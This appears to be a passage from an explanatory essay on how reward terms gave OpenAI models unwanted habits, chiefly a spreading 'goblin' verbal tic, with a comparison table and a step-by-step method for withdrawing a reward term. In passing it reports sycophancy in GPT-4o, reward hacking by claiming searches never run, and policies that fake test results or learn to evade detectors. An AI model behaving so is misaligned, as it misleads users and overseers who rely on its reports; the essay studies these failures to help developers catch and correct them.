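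After GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had noticed mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but neither increase seemed alarming at the time.

Mentions of "goblin" rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions per response were about 78 times as high with the personality as without it.

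OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half if creatures had no effect on the score. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward favoured the word itself or a playful style that often came with it. Replacing the creature in saved answers and scoring them again would separate the two. The distinction makes little difference to training, because the update reinforces the whole answer, including the creature word.

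The reward applied only to conversations with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread to other conversations. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. Training on the models' outputs probably spread the habit further. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

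OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It launched without the personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the habit when they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

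### Which logs would have caught them earlier

| Case | Deliberate or accidental | What raised the alarm | What would have caught it earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Deliberate promotion of user ratings | Early use after release | A sycophancy rate for the combined model, with and without the new signal |
| GPT-5.1 | Apparently accidental | An audit for new misbehaviour | The share of claimed searches for which the tool log contains a real search |
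| Goblins | Deliberate reward for a style, accidental reward for creatures | Complaints from users and staff | Word frequencies for each personality, and rewards for answers with and without each fast-growing word |

The logs in the last column would have needed different amounts of foresight. OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy as a risk for GPT-4o, so its developers could have named that measure in advance. For the browser, a developer would only have needed to ask the fourth question about promotion, which is how the model could earn this credit without doing anything useful. Nobody could have been expected to include goblins in a list of things to log. Only a broad search for changes in the text would have found them, and someone would still have had to decide that they mattered.

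The evidence in all three cases comes from OpenAI, which chose what to publish. OpenAI itself explained the GPT-4o and goblin cases, but the cause of calculator hacking is only an inference. Its accounts don't give the weights of the reward terms or compare full training runs with and without the suspect term, as DeepSeek did for language consistency. Outsiders can check some of the behaviour using public data. When Williams and colleagues tried their method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's private data. But public conversations can show only how often a model does something, not which reward caused it.

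### Withdrawing a term

Removing a reward term stops it from teaching the policy anything more, but doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Suppose the policy uses a verbal tic in a share $q$ of its answers, and answers with the tic earn $\Delta$ more reward on average. In a simple model with one adjustable parameter, an update changes the log-odds of the tic by

$$\eta\, q(1-q)\,\Delta$$

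where $\eta$ is the step size. While $\Delta$ is positive, the tic spreads. When the developers remove the term, $\Delta$ falls to zero and so does the change. If the tic had grown from 1% of answers to 20%, it stays at about 20%. A KL penalty pulls it back only if the reference model dates from before the habit, and a small penalty does so slowly.

The measured rate can also fall without any change to the model. The Nerdy personality accounted for two thirds of goblin mentions, so retiring it would alone have cut them by about that much. The GPT-5.5 result shows why the remaining third mattered.

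A fuller withdrawal goes like this:

1. Limit the harm to users. If the model is already in use, restore the previous version or add an instruction to the system prompt. An instruction is quick, but it leaves the habit in the model's parameters.
2. Set the term's weight to zero and keep logging the metric, so that its later course is visible.
3. Go back to a checkpoint from before the promotion and retrain without the term. If the term was worth having, rewrite it first and put the new version through the same tests as any other candidate.
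4. Find everything the affected policy wrote while the term was active, including fine-tuning examples, preference data and answers used to train judges. Remove it or check it before training on it again.
5. Replace any diagnostic that training has used up.
6. Test for the habit in the retrained model, including on tasks where the reward never applied.

The third step loses all the other progress made since the promotion. For a harmless habit, an instruction and a fix in the next model may be enough. The case for retraining is stronger if the policy has learned to delete users' files or fake its test results. Penalising the behaviour in the current policy keeps the other progress, but it requires a detector, which the policy may learn to evade.

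The fourth step is easy to neglect. If 20% of the fine-tuning examples contain the tic, a model trained on them will tend to produce it at a similar rate, even if training restarts from a clean checkpoint. Filtering by content works only for signs that the developers know about. A search for goblins would have missed the pigeons, and deleting every example with an animal would have removed legitimate mentions of frogs. It is safer to record which checkpoint wrote each generated example and which reward terms were active, so that developers can remove whole batches by origin.

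A metric that is no longer a useful check because a model was trained on it may become useful again if the model is retrained on clean data from a checkpoint that predates the metric's promotion, since the retrained model has never been rewarded for it. Evaluations can also lose their value when their data overlaps with the training data. The GPT-5.4 card notes a partial overlap for its two tests of prompt injection, in which a tool's output contains hidden instructions meant to mislead the model. The tests therefore don't measure how the model handles new attacks. OpenAI also decided to leave the two disputed evaluations of written reasoning out of future cards until it had better versions.

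The final test needs a sample large enough to detect the habit at its original rate. Developers would have to check about 27,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of calculator hacking at GPT-5.2's rate. If they checked 1,000 and found none, they would have learned almost nothing, because a model that still had the habit at its original rate would pass that test about 90% of the time.
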